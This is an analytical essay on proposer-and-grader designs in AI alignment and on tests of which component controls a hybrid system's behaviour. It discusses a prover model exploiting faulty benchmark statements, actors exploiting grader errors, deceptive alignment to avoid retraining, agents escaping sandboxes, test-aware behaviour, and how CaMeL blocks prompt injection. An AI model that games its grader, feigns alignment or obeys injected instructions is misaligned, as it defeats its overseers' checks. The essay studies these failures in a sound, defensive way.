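In all of these cases, Lean appeared to accept something that nobody had proved. A proof can also be valid but establish something other than what its readers think, and a better kernel would not prevent this.

For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) can't go below zero, so Lean defines $2-5$ as 0. The claim that some number $n$ smaller than 5 satisfies $n-5=0$ is false in ordinary arithmetic, but if $n$ is declared as a natural number in Lean, the claim is true and $n=2$ proves it.

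Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. The variants overlap, so these figures aren't error rates. Only a reader who understood the mathematics could spot some of the other defects. For example, the Lean version of a textbook exercise about finite-dimensional spaces left out "finite-dimensional".

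Contradictory assumptions make a theorem especially easy to prove, because anything follows from them. One problem stated that $N$ was the smallest number with a certain repeating property. As formalised, zero always had the property, so the assumptions could never hold and the theorem was vacuously true.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved at least one problem by deriving a contradiction from a faulty formal statement. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss the example, an algebra problem with a mistake in its Lean version. Zhu suggested that training may have taught the model to recognise such mistakes. One example can't establish that, but the reward would certainly have favoured recognising them. Faulty statements can also lower a model's score, because many are false and can't be proved.

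Comparator confirms that a proof matches the statement in the trusted file, but a person still has to check that the file correctly expresses what they mean. The same difficulty arises when a language model writes a planner's formal problem.

### From mathematics to the world

Mathematical proof is close to the best case for an automatic scorer. People can state exactly what they want, and the written proof contains everything needed to judge it. If the scorer accepts a false proof, it usually does no harm before someone finds the error, and anyone can check the proof again with different software.

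Some practical tasks come close to this. A faster routine for multiplying matrices should give the same output as the slow one, and an engineer can specify that requirement exactly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. These are reasonable uses because efficiency is measurable, although a measurement covers only what somebody thought to include.

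Even a proof about a program doesn't cover everything the program does when it runs. kirancodes (2026), in *who watches the watchers*, tested lean-zip, a file-compression program with a Lean proof of correctness, and found two bugs. One was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no specification.

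Many actions have no exact specification. Suppose an evolutionary search writes control programs for a warehouse robot and scores them by the number of parcels scanned per hour. A program that scans every parcel twice will beat one that does the job properly. If the manager changes the rule to count each parcel once, a later program may leave the heavy parcels until the end of the shift, or block an aisle that other workers need. Each change to the rule addresses a problem that somebody has already noticed, perhaps after it has done damage.

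A proof of False in Lean always means that something is wrong with the checker, so people can look for such a proof without knowing where the flaw is. The manager has no equivalent sign that the warehouse score is flawed, because a program that gets 900 scans an hour may be very good or very bad.

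## The dispute in alignment theory over proposing and grading

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated a larger version of the warehouse manager's problem since the 2010s. They disagree about whether a good judge can make it safe to use plans from an untrusted source, especially when the source is more capable than the judge.

### Approval-directed agents

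Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur doesn't pursue a goal of his own. For each available action he estimates the rating $r(a)$ that Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length, and he takes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)].$$

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore use powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

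Because Hugh judges actions rather than results, Arthur can perform only as well as the weaker of the two. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects such an agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur acts half-heartedly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might work against its users and hide the problem.

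The choice of rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates unnecessary caution 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur does not cross.

Christiano also notes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find those actions. He proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur then wouldn't look for Hugh's mistakes, since Hugh would disapprove of looking. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the idea is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way without goals arising inside it. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects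 several readers' doubts. One reader objects that without explicit mathematics for what the agent does instead of maximising a score, approval-direction may reduce to maximising one after all.

### A planner with a ban on harm

A short forum proposal for "friendly" AI leaves the judging to a classical symbolic planner. A language model translates the situation into STRIPS, a forerunner of PDDL. The planner finds a plan, and the system translates it back into ordinary language or commands. For safety, the planner would either contain a formal definition of not harming humans or run sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of a text, at every planning step.

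The planner generates its own candidates, so the language model can't leave a plan off the list, but it does write the state description. Suppose the planner must avoid every state in which a person is injured, and the language model describes the action "give the patient the tablets" without mentioning the patient's allergy. No rule then connects the tablets with an injury, so the planner approves the action.

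Seth Herd, who works on the alignment of language-model agents, replied that he didn't think anyone could strictly formalise not harming humans. He expects designers to write elaborate rules in ordinary language instead, and the system's plans to be reviewed both by the system itself and by people using AI tools.

Herd is probably right about harm in general, but many particular harms are easier, as the airline agent's ban on cancelling a stranger's ticket shows. His alternative also has a drawback for anyone who wants a symbolic executive, because a network has to interpret rules written in ordinary language. The proposal's author likewise accepts that classical planning may become unmanageable in a complicated world, and that giving the language model more of the planning would bring back the black box, although perhaps in smaller pieces that are easier to interpret.

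### Turner's argument

In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against designs in which an *actor* searches for plans that a *grader* will rate highly. In the terms used so far, these are a proposer and a scorer. The argument has four premises:

1. The actor's main or only aim is a high grade.
2. The actor can choose from an enormous number of plans, and some of them would get a very high grade by mistake.
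3. Nobody can build a grader that is right about all of these plans.
4. The actor is capable enough to find the mistakes.

If a plan's mistaken grade is higher than the best correct one, the actor will choose that plan. Even a rare grading error can affect many plans. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans, so a grader that overrates only one in a trillion still overrates a hundred million.

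Turner illustrates the first premise with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, while the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother's attraction to the gym teacher biases her judgement, so that she overrates time spent near the gym, and he starts to exploit this. The second child might discover the same trick by chance, but he has no reason to look for it.

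Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He concludes that designers should stop building one part of a system to deceive another and instead try to give the AI the right values directly.

Several readers disputed the conclusion. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that plans may exploit errors in a grader, but argued that the alternative has the same weakness, because whoever instils the values can also get them slightly wrong. The second child might come to value difficult courses instead of hard work, and enrol in harder and harder ones while his grades fall. An AI meant to value diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once rewarded a picture by mistake. Shah also thought the third premise requires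 too much, since a grader has to withstand only the plans that this actor can find, and it can examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Turner answered that values tolerate imperfection much better than graders do, because an agent doesn't search for flaws in its own values. This remains their main disagreement, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

Another objection, which Turner credits partly to Evan Hubinger, is that some graders have no errors to exploit, such as one that gives a score of 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and restricted his claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves. The restriction matters a good deal for symbolic executives, because a plan checker such as VAL accepts plans that nobody could have written in advance and checks them exactly, but only against the formal problem.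 Turner's third premise is weak for a task like stacking blocks but strong for one like running a hospital.

Wei Dai suggested that an AI that searches less thoroughly for the best plan might lose to one that searches more. He also doubted that a narrower search is safe, since people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner replied that a full search wastes effort on defending the grader from the searcher, and that when people fall for bad ideas, someone else has usually shaped those ideas to persuade them.

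In a further exchange, one commenter distinguished an agent that carries out whichever plan its evaluator rates best from an agent whose goal is to obtain high ratings. People arguably fit the first description, since they do what seems like a good idea to them, while someone who seeks only the feeling of having had a good idea fits the second. Turner said he did not dispute this distinction. In a hybrid system, the $\arg\max$ in the executive is therefore not enough to establish his first premise, which is about what the proposer is trying to do.

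### If the proposer only samples

A network that draws a few plans from a fixed distribution doesn't optimize for a high grade, so the first premise fails and the full argument doesn't apply. The remaining problem is the *optimizer's curse*, which means that the option with the highest estimated value has probably been overestimated.

Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The winning plan's average score and average true value are then as follows.

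| Plans sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winning plan's score is error however long the list is, but longer lists still produce better plans. The curse therefore makes the executive overconfident here without making its choices bad.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous, as the earlier best-of-n example showed. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and scores 100, while every other plan scores 9. An actor that searches all the plans will always pick such a plan, but an executive that chooses among 16 samples will pick one only about 0.0016 per cent of the time. The quantilizer discussed earlier gets its guarantee from the same kind of limit on search. Turner allows for this difference, noting that the curse comes in degrees and that someone who compares three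 research projects while in a bad mood may choose badly but is unlikely to die as a result.

Sampling protects people only from plans that the network seldom proposes. As Shah pointed out, a designer who relies on a short list has to ask how the plans on it arose. If 10 per cent of a network's plans do harm that the grader can't detect, a list of three will include at least one such plan 27 per cent of the time. The protection also weakens when the executive sends back reasons for its rejections, because the next proposals then depend on those reasons. Such feedback improved the plans in STARS and LLM-Modulo, but it would also help a proposer that was searching for flaws in the grader.

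### Byrnes's model of the brain

In his series on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes an architecture in which a partly innate system judges the thoughts that a learned system proposes. The *thought generator*, which corresponds mostly to the cortex, produces a thought such as "I'll get up and open the window". Learned *thought assessors* predict whether the thought would lead to things that matter to the body, such as pain or food. The *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains innate circuits, uses these predictions to judge the thought. If the judgement is favourable, the thought persists and may lead to action. Otherwise the thought generator produces another one.

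The steering subsystem has no concept of windows, so it depends on the assessors to connect a new idea with an innate drive. It can correct them later, when the person feels the fresh air or the cold. This resembles a rule engine that scores plans using a network's forecasts, except that the assessors keep learning from experience.

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes uses this picture to revive part of Christiano's idea. An AI that seeks a good future evaluation from a person might brainwash that person to get it. Following an earlier discussion by Abram Demski, Byrnes considers an AI that evaluates each plan by the person's *current* standards. The person would object to brainwashing now, so the plan gets a low score even if the person would be delighted with it after being brainwashed.

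Byrnes's example is a man who admires someone honest and takes pride in his own honesty. He could win his hero's praise with a lie, but when he considers lying, he imagines his hero being appalled. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the arrangement is possible in a capable mind, but he names two unsolved problems. First, the AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation must stand in for the person, and the imitation may be wrong. Second, the person may know too little to judge a plan that involves undiscovered physics. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design.

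### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, makes a stronger claim for a design with a built-in evaluator. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, sets out this architecture for machines whose behaviour comes from intrinsic objectives.

A perception module turns sensor data into a representation $s_0$ of the current state. A learned *world model* $M$ predicts how each action would change it, and the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. In its simplest form, the search is

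$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1}=M(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term measures how far the final state is from completing the task. The others are guardrails that penalise dangerous states along the way. LeCun's slides in *World Models* (2026) describe the guardrails as safety constraints in the text and as costs in the diagrams. If the costs are simply added, the system will select a plan that lowers the task cost by 10 units and raises the guardrail cost by 8, whereas a strict constraint would rule that plan out.

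Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two sources for the costs. The designers build in an *intrinsic cost* that training can't change. It measures immediate discomfort, including damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded constraints on its behaviour. A trainable *critic* predicts the future intrinsic cost.

LeCun's evaluator is therefore built in, but unlike a symbolic plan checker, it computes a number from a state that neural networks have perceived or predicted. Engineers can permanently set the formula for "too close to a person", but the result will still be wrong if the networks misperceive the distance or wrongly predict that the person will step aside.

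### Is the design safe?

LeCun (2024) lists among his aims systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The argument has some force because a system that can act only by minimising explicit costs gives engineers a definite place to put a safety requirement, which an ordinary language model lacks.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) replies that nobody knows what to put there. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it, perhaps by deceiving them. Removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, according to Byrnes, because almost any strong goal gives a machine a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Treating the machine kindly wouldn't be enough either,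 since kindness doesn't make a sociopath kind.

LeCun's paper also suggests social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise, and disliking human pain. Byrnes works out one way to build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and answer five questions on a scale of 1 to 10, such as whether a nearby human is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict their answers, and engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

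A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin could score almost perfectly, because the people would be nearby, free of pain, and full of praise for whoever supplied the drug. Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily do this, only that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to think it wouldn't. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to rate plans unlike any that the machine has tried. The machine's process for generating plans favours whatever these two rate highest. Freezing the network prevents the machine from rewriting it, but also preserves the network's mistakes.

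LeCun's system has Turner's problem in an unusually direct form because it searches for low-cost actions by design. A slide deck by LeCun (2022) lists gradient descent among the possible search methods. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the predicted cost, whether the cost falls because the plan is better or because the prediction is wrong.

Byrnes's objection is weaker for narrow uses. A factory robot with a few hundred possible movements and a simple limit on force has few strange plans available to it. Byrnes is concerned with machines that can invent new technology, the kind LeCun hopes to build. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's objections.

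LeCun hasn't become more worried. In his slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he again promises systems that are controllable and safe, and AMI Labs says that its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported his views on recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. According to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. A leak explains how an agent got out but not why its plans were harmful once it was out, and a guardrail cost would have to prevent such plans.

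Later that month, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, also reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His 2024 slogan implied a less favorable view of fine-tuning. None of these statements specifies the cost function that Byrnes asked for.

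### Training on the judge's verdicts

A proposer that starts as a harmless sampler may not stay one. In LeCun's design, the system can find good actions by slow planning and use them to train a *policy module*, a network that suggests actions directly. According to LeCun, this module can supply the starting point for later planning or act without any planning. The planner may exploit any gap in the costs, and the policy module then learns to propose the same kind of action. When the module acts alone, the judge does not check the particular action it takes.

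A common form of reinforcement learning shows how strong this effect can be. It rewards a network for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original habits $p$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal result of training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}.$$

The plan that occurs once in a million samples scores 100, while everything else scores 9. If $\beta$ is 10, training multiplies the odds of that plan by $e^{9.1}$, or about 9,000, and it makes up 0.9 per cent of proposals. An executive that picks the best of 16 then chooses it 13 per cent of the time, up from 0.0016 per cent before training. If $\beta$ is 5, training alone raises the plan's share of proposals to about 99 per cent.

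This can happen even if the network doesn't understand the judge, as the case of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed. Turner's first premise is about an actor that wants high grades, but training against a grader can produce much the same plans even if the network has no desires.

### When the proposer is itself a searcher

Training might also produce a network that does have aims. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Training searches possible networks for one that scores well on the *base objective*. A network can score well by running its own search, comparing possible actions by an internal standard, the *mesa-objective*. Training selects for good behaviour on the training tasks, so the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective in ways that didn't affect that behaviour.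 The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception. Christiano's essay similarly argues that agents selected for winning approval in test cases need not seek it elsewhere.

In the earlier example with actions A, B, C and D, a sampler with poor coverage sometimes leaves out D and A, and the executive then picks B. A mesa-optimiser that preferred B and could predict the scores would always leave out D and A. The executive would then pick B every time without making an error, and each list would still look reasonable.

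The most worrying case in the 2019 paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves well in training to preserve its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires a network that has an objective extending beyond the current round of training, can recognize that training may modify it, and predicts that this threat will eventually end. Such a proposer would submit good plans as long as it predicted that bad ones would lead to retraining, so a clean record with the grader would be weak evidence about its later plans.

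The paper is a theoretical analysis and doesn't establish that any particular proposer works this way. Some supporters of language-model agents argue that a single pass through a network is probably too little computation for a very dangerous search, and that people can read and edit the program that connects the passes. This argument is reasonable for a model that answers at once, but less reassuring for one that reasons for thousands of words before proposing a plan, unless the written reasoning faithfully records how the model arrived at the plan.

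### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants the system that proposes ideas to have no aims of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) describes LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build an honest AI that can also serve as a guardrail for other systems.

Bengio and colleagues describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* has one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. It gives probabilities instead of committing itself to one theory, and it learns to explain the world, not to act in it or please anyone. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action $a$ does harm, and block the action if

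$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, \text{data}) > \tau,$$

where people choose the threshold $\tau$. Keeping several theories in play makes this more cautious than a single forecast. If a theory with a probability of 90 per cent implies no risk and one with 10 per cent implies a 30 per cent risk, the estimate is 3 per cent, which is enough to block the action when $\tau$ is 1 per cent.

Scientist AI would have no goals that could bias the theories or experiments it proposes, so any omissions would come from gaps in its knowledge. As a guardrail, it would grade another system's actions, and its lack of goals wouldn't stop that system from searching for actions whose danger Scientist AI underestimates. A goalless predictor can also become part of an agent if somebody repeatedly asks it which action would achieve a goal and then carries out the answer.

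### What each side assumes about the proposer

Christiano's approach requires a proposer that predicts its overseer's judgement without looking for the overseer's mistakes, even in the individual steps of its reasoning. The hybrid planning proposal depends less on the proposer not looking for mistakes, but it requires more accuracy, because the ban on harm works only if the language model records every relevant danger in the planner's language.

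Turner assumes that the proposer wants high grades and is clever enough to get them dishonestly. His strongest conclusion doesn't follow if the proposer only samples proposals and nobody trains it on the grader's verdicts. His alternative assumes that training can produce a system with good enough values, but verifying that a system has them is as hard as verifying that a grader is secure.

LeCun has to assume that a search for low-cost actions won't reach states that the cost function scores wrongly. This is plausible if the machine has few options and engineers have tested most of them. Byrnes assumes a machine inventive enough to find untested options, and for such a machine his objection seems stronger than any reply LeCun has given. Bengio assumes that training for accurate explanation produces no hidden aims. If a mesa-optimiser can arise from training on prediction alone, Scientist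 AI could have the same problem as the agents it is meant to check.

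## Tests that would show which part controls behaviour

Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a network has hidden aims, but engineers can measure how much its proposals change what a system does. They have to change one part of the system and see whether its actions change, because the system's log is a poor guide. Suppose a warehouse robot's log records the candidate list, the scores and the executive's pick for 100 decisions. It will show that the executive made every final pick, even if the proposer left the best action off every list.

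In the five tests below, *separation* means that the executive's rules determine what the system does and the proposer makes little difference.

### Replacing one component at a time

The proposer's influence can be tested by running the system on saved state descriptions from, say, 100 real situations, first with the original proposer and then with a different one. The scorer, the outcome model, the fallback action and the list length stay the same. The test uses saved situations because two robots that act differently at the first step will face different situations from then on. If the actions hardly change, that is evidence for separation, but if many change, the proposer is shaping the choice.

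If the proposer samples, some actions will change by chance, so the original system has to run twice to measure this variation. If two identical runs differ in 15 situations, a proposer swap that changes 18 is weak evidence of the proposer's influence. A small change doesn't prove that the proposer has little influence either, because two networks trained on similar data may omit the same options. The two priors in the Leela experiment, for instance, came from a single network. A swap also can't explain the proposer's influence, since poor coverage and a hidden aim can alter the same actions.

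The test of the scorer keeps the proposer fixed and changes how the scorer ranks actions. For example, an engineer might give battery life more weight than speed. The test should use situations where the old and new weights favour different actions, since otherwise the same action may be best under both. If the robot switches to routes that save power, the executive has a real choice. If it keeps taking the fast routes because the proposer's lists contain no others, the new weights have no effect, which is evidence against separation. The HARMONIC experiment replaced the whole strategic layer, so it measured the effect of more than a change in weights.

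A robot that responds well to the new scorer may still have a restrictive proposer. The test shows that the lists contain some variety, but neither scorer can select an option that is missing from every list.

### An invented two-by-two example

Replacing the neural network, the symbolic layer, or both gives four versions of the system, counting the original. In this invented example, each version is given the same 100 situations, and the table shows how often it acts differently from the original.

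| | Original scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposer | 0 | 20 |
| New proposer | 60 | 78 |

Suppose replacing the proposer alone changes the action in 60 situations, replacing the scorer alone changes it in 20, and 10 situations are in both groups. Then the action changes only with the new proposer in 50 situations and only with the new scorer in 10, so at least one of the single replacements changes it in $60+20-10=70$ situations.

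Replacing both parts changed the action in 78 situations. If the two changes never cancel out, there are eight situations where only replacing both makes a difference, and testing one part at a time would miss them. In these, the new proposer lists an option that the new scorer would choose, but the original scorer rates that option poorly and the original proposer never lists it.

The counts depend on which replacements the engineer tried, so dividing 60 by 80 does not show that the proposer has 75 per cent of the control. A new proposer that listed the same options in a different order would have changed no actions. A new scorer that reversed the original ranking would have changed the action wherever a list held two options with different scores, which could be all 100 situations. With those two replacements, the same robot could have produced counts of 0 and 100 instead of 60 and 20.

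The scorer's effect also depends on which proposer supplies the lists. If the new proposer's lists are more varied, changing the scorer might alter 45 actions, compared with 20 with the original proposer.

The counts are still useful if engineers choose the replacements in advance and pick ones they might actually install, such as next year's language model or a stricter safety rule. Trying several of each gives a range of counts. The engineers should also look at what changed, because 60 swaps between equally good routes may matter less than one route that passes too close to a person. The logs can't be used for any of this, because in all four versions they show the executive making all 100 final picks.

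### Looking for missing options

In a small domain, a program can list every available action and score them all. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the full set of actions and $\mathcal{C}$ the candidate list, the loss from omission is

$$L=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}U(a)-\max_{a\in\mathcal{C}}U(a).$$

In the earlier four-action example, the list {A, B, C} has a loss of 2 and {B, C} has a loss of 4. The test measures how often $L$ is above zero and its average size. Rare and small losses are evidence for separation, while frequent or large ones show that the list often stops the executive from taking its first choice.

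Comparing the network with chance helps in judging it. A random list of 5 actions out of 20 omits the best one 75 per cent of the time. A network that omits it 30 per cent of the time is much better than random, but the executive still cannot select its first choice in those cases.

It also matters which actions are missing. If they are mostly rare or complicated, poor coverage is a likely explanation. If the network leaves A and D off the list whenever they would score higher than B, but includes them when they wouldn't, the omissions depend on the scores and should be investigated further.

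Even if enumeration shows that the best action is on all 100 lists, the true omission rate could be about 3 per cent. The network may also do better in a small domain than in the large ones where people need its help. And "best" means best according to the scorer, so the test can't reveal the scorer's mistakes.

In a larger domain, the executive can add its own candidates, generated by written rules, a classical planner or random sampling. The test records how often the executive selects one of them. If it often does, the proposer's lists were limiting the choice. If it seldom does, either the lists were good or the executive's generator is weak. An engineer can find out which by removing a known good action from the proposer's list and checking whether the generator produces it.

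Random sampling gives a rough limit on how many better actions the list leaves out. Suppose the executive draws 300 actions at random and none beats the best one on the list. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 1 per cent of the available actions would beat it. This is reassuring if there are 1,000 actions, but if there are $10^{20}$ plans, up to about $10^{18}$ of them could still be better.

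An added candidate can also win because the scorer overrates it, so someone should check a sample of the winners by other means.

### Changing the state description

None of these tests can detect influence through the state description, because they all keep it fixed. To measure that influence, people can write correct descriptions of some recorded situations. The executive then scores the same candidate list twice, once with the network's description and once with the corrected one. If it nearly always picks the same action, that is evidence for separation, but if the correction often changes the action, the network has been influencing the choice through its description.

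Changing one entry in the description at a time shows which entries affect the choice of action. An engineer might mark an open aisle as blocked, or move a person two metres closer to the robot. If the network wrongly reports that an aisle is blocked in 4 per cent of situations, and that error changes the chosen action in half of them, it changes about 2 per cent of the robot's actions. If the proposer also reads the description, the test needs a second run with new lists of proposed actions, since the same error can change which actions are proposed.

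The corrected description can contain only what the system has symbols for. If the system has no symbol for a wet floor, neither version will include the wet floor, and the test will show no difference even if the robot is about to slip.

A capable proposer might behave differently when tested, which would undermine all five tests.

### Influence and adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper explains this with the example of a rock that blocks a pipe. The rock has a large effect without aiming at it, since it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

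Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70.$$

If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it will choose left, which shows that it is an agent. To find out what it values, they can break the link between its position and the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm for finding agents. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that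 agents choose optimally.

The test has to include a chance to learn, because most networks trained by reinforcement learning would keep following the same policy if the world changed after training ended. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained network by itself.

For a hybrid system, this suggests a test of whether the proposer's lists adapt to the scorer:

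1. Record the lists that the proposer produces with the original scorer.
2. Install a new scorer without retraining the proposer, and record the lists again.
3. Retrain a copy of the proposer with rewards that depend on what the new scorer picks.
4. Retrain a second copy with the original scorer, and a third with rewards that don't depend on the picks at all.

The last step is a control, because any retraining may change the lists somewhat. Suppose the first copy lists action D in 80 of 100 situations, while the other two each list it in 10. The consequences of listing D under the new scorer then explain most of the difference. In that case, the proposer together with its training process meets the definition. If all three copies produce similar lists, the test has found no adaptation to this change of scorer.

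A proposer with fixed weights and poor coverage influences the action through its omissions, but it doesn't adapt, so those omissions stay the same when engineers repair the scorer. If a proposer does adapt, the next round of training may lead it to another gap after engineers repair the first, as happened when new adversaries beat each patched version of KataGo. Conversely, a proposer's lists may change greatly after retraining without affecting the action, because the executive considers every option anyway.

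A language model can adapt even when its weights are fixed. STARS got different proposals from a model just by telling it why the earlier ones had failed. It would therefore be sensible to repeat the second step with a description of the new scorer in the model's prompt.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a case in which a human may override an agent's decisions. The agent's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. A proposer trained with an executive that can veto its proposals is in much the same position, so its proposals would probably adapt to the veto.

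*Actor-critic* systems also show why testing the proposer alone can be misleading. The actor takes the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic is meant to predict rewards accurately. Someone who models only the critic as an agent could conclude that the system aims only at accuracy and not at influencing the world, but the two parts together do pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. A proposer and its scorer could likewise share an aim that a test of either one might not reveal.

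### Noninterference

Computer security has a much stricter idea of separation. A program has *noninterference* if some of its inputs can't affect certain outputs at all. The original purpose was to protect secrets, so that a user without clearance would get the same output whatever secret data the machine was processing. The same definition works for untrusted inputs. If $t$ is the trusted input, $u$ and $u'$ are any two untrusted inputs, and $F$ is the protected output, then

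$$F(t,u)=F(t,u').$$

Noninterference can be applied to a hybrid system by treating the candidate list as the untrusted input and the chosen action as the protected output. The executive would then have to choose the same action whatever the list contained. The proposer could at most save time, for example by suggesting the order in which the executive checks a complete set of options. This removes most of the reason for having a proposer, but noninterference can be a sensible requirement for a narrower output, such as which tools a program uses.

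One changed action in a swap test disproves noninterference if nothing else varied. Establishing noninterference requires a mathematical proof, because no number of unchanged actions is enough. A log isn't enough either, since noninterference is defined by comparing what happens under different inputs, and a log records what happened under only one of them.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem that limits how much untrusted input can affect a program's visible results, for programs in a small language designed for AI agents. Every value in the language has a label that records whether it is secret or untrusted, and anything computed from it inherits the label. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results. It allows untrusted input to affect whether the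 program finishes. If the program fails to finish 4 per cent of the time with one version of the input and 2 per cent with another, the statistical distance between their visible results is at most the average, 3 per cent. The theorem covers programs that a language model writes while the agent is running, and the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a related idea to agents that use tools. It defends against *prompt injection*, in which somebody puts instructions into a web page or email and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works roughly like this:

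1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the untrusted material, and writes a short program that contains all the steps.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second language model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a name or a date, and the interpreter stores it as a variable.
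4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, written policies use this information to allow or block the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that a meeting is at three. The program reads the messages, has the second model extract the address, and sends the text. The messages cannot add another step, because the program was complete before either model read them. A misleading message could still change the address, but a policy can block the sending step if the address came from an untrusted source.

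CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, though the text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The model that reads untrusted text is therefore separated from the choice of steps, but a neural network still makes that choice, because the planning model is itself a network and writes the whole program. In the terms used for other hybrids, the planning model is a proposer that submits one candidate, and the policies have a veto.

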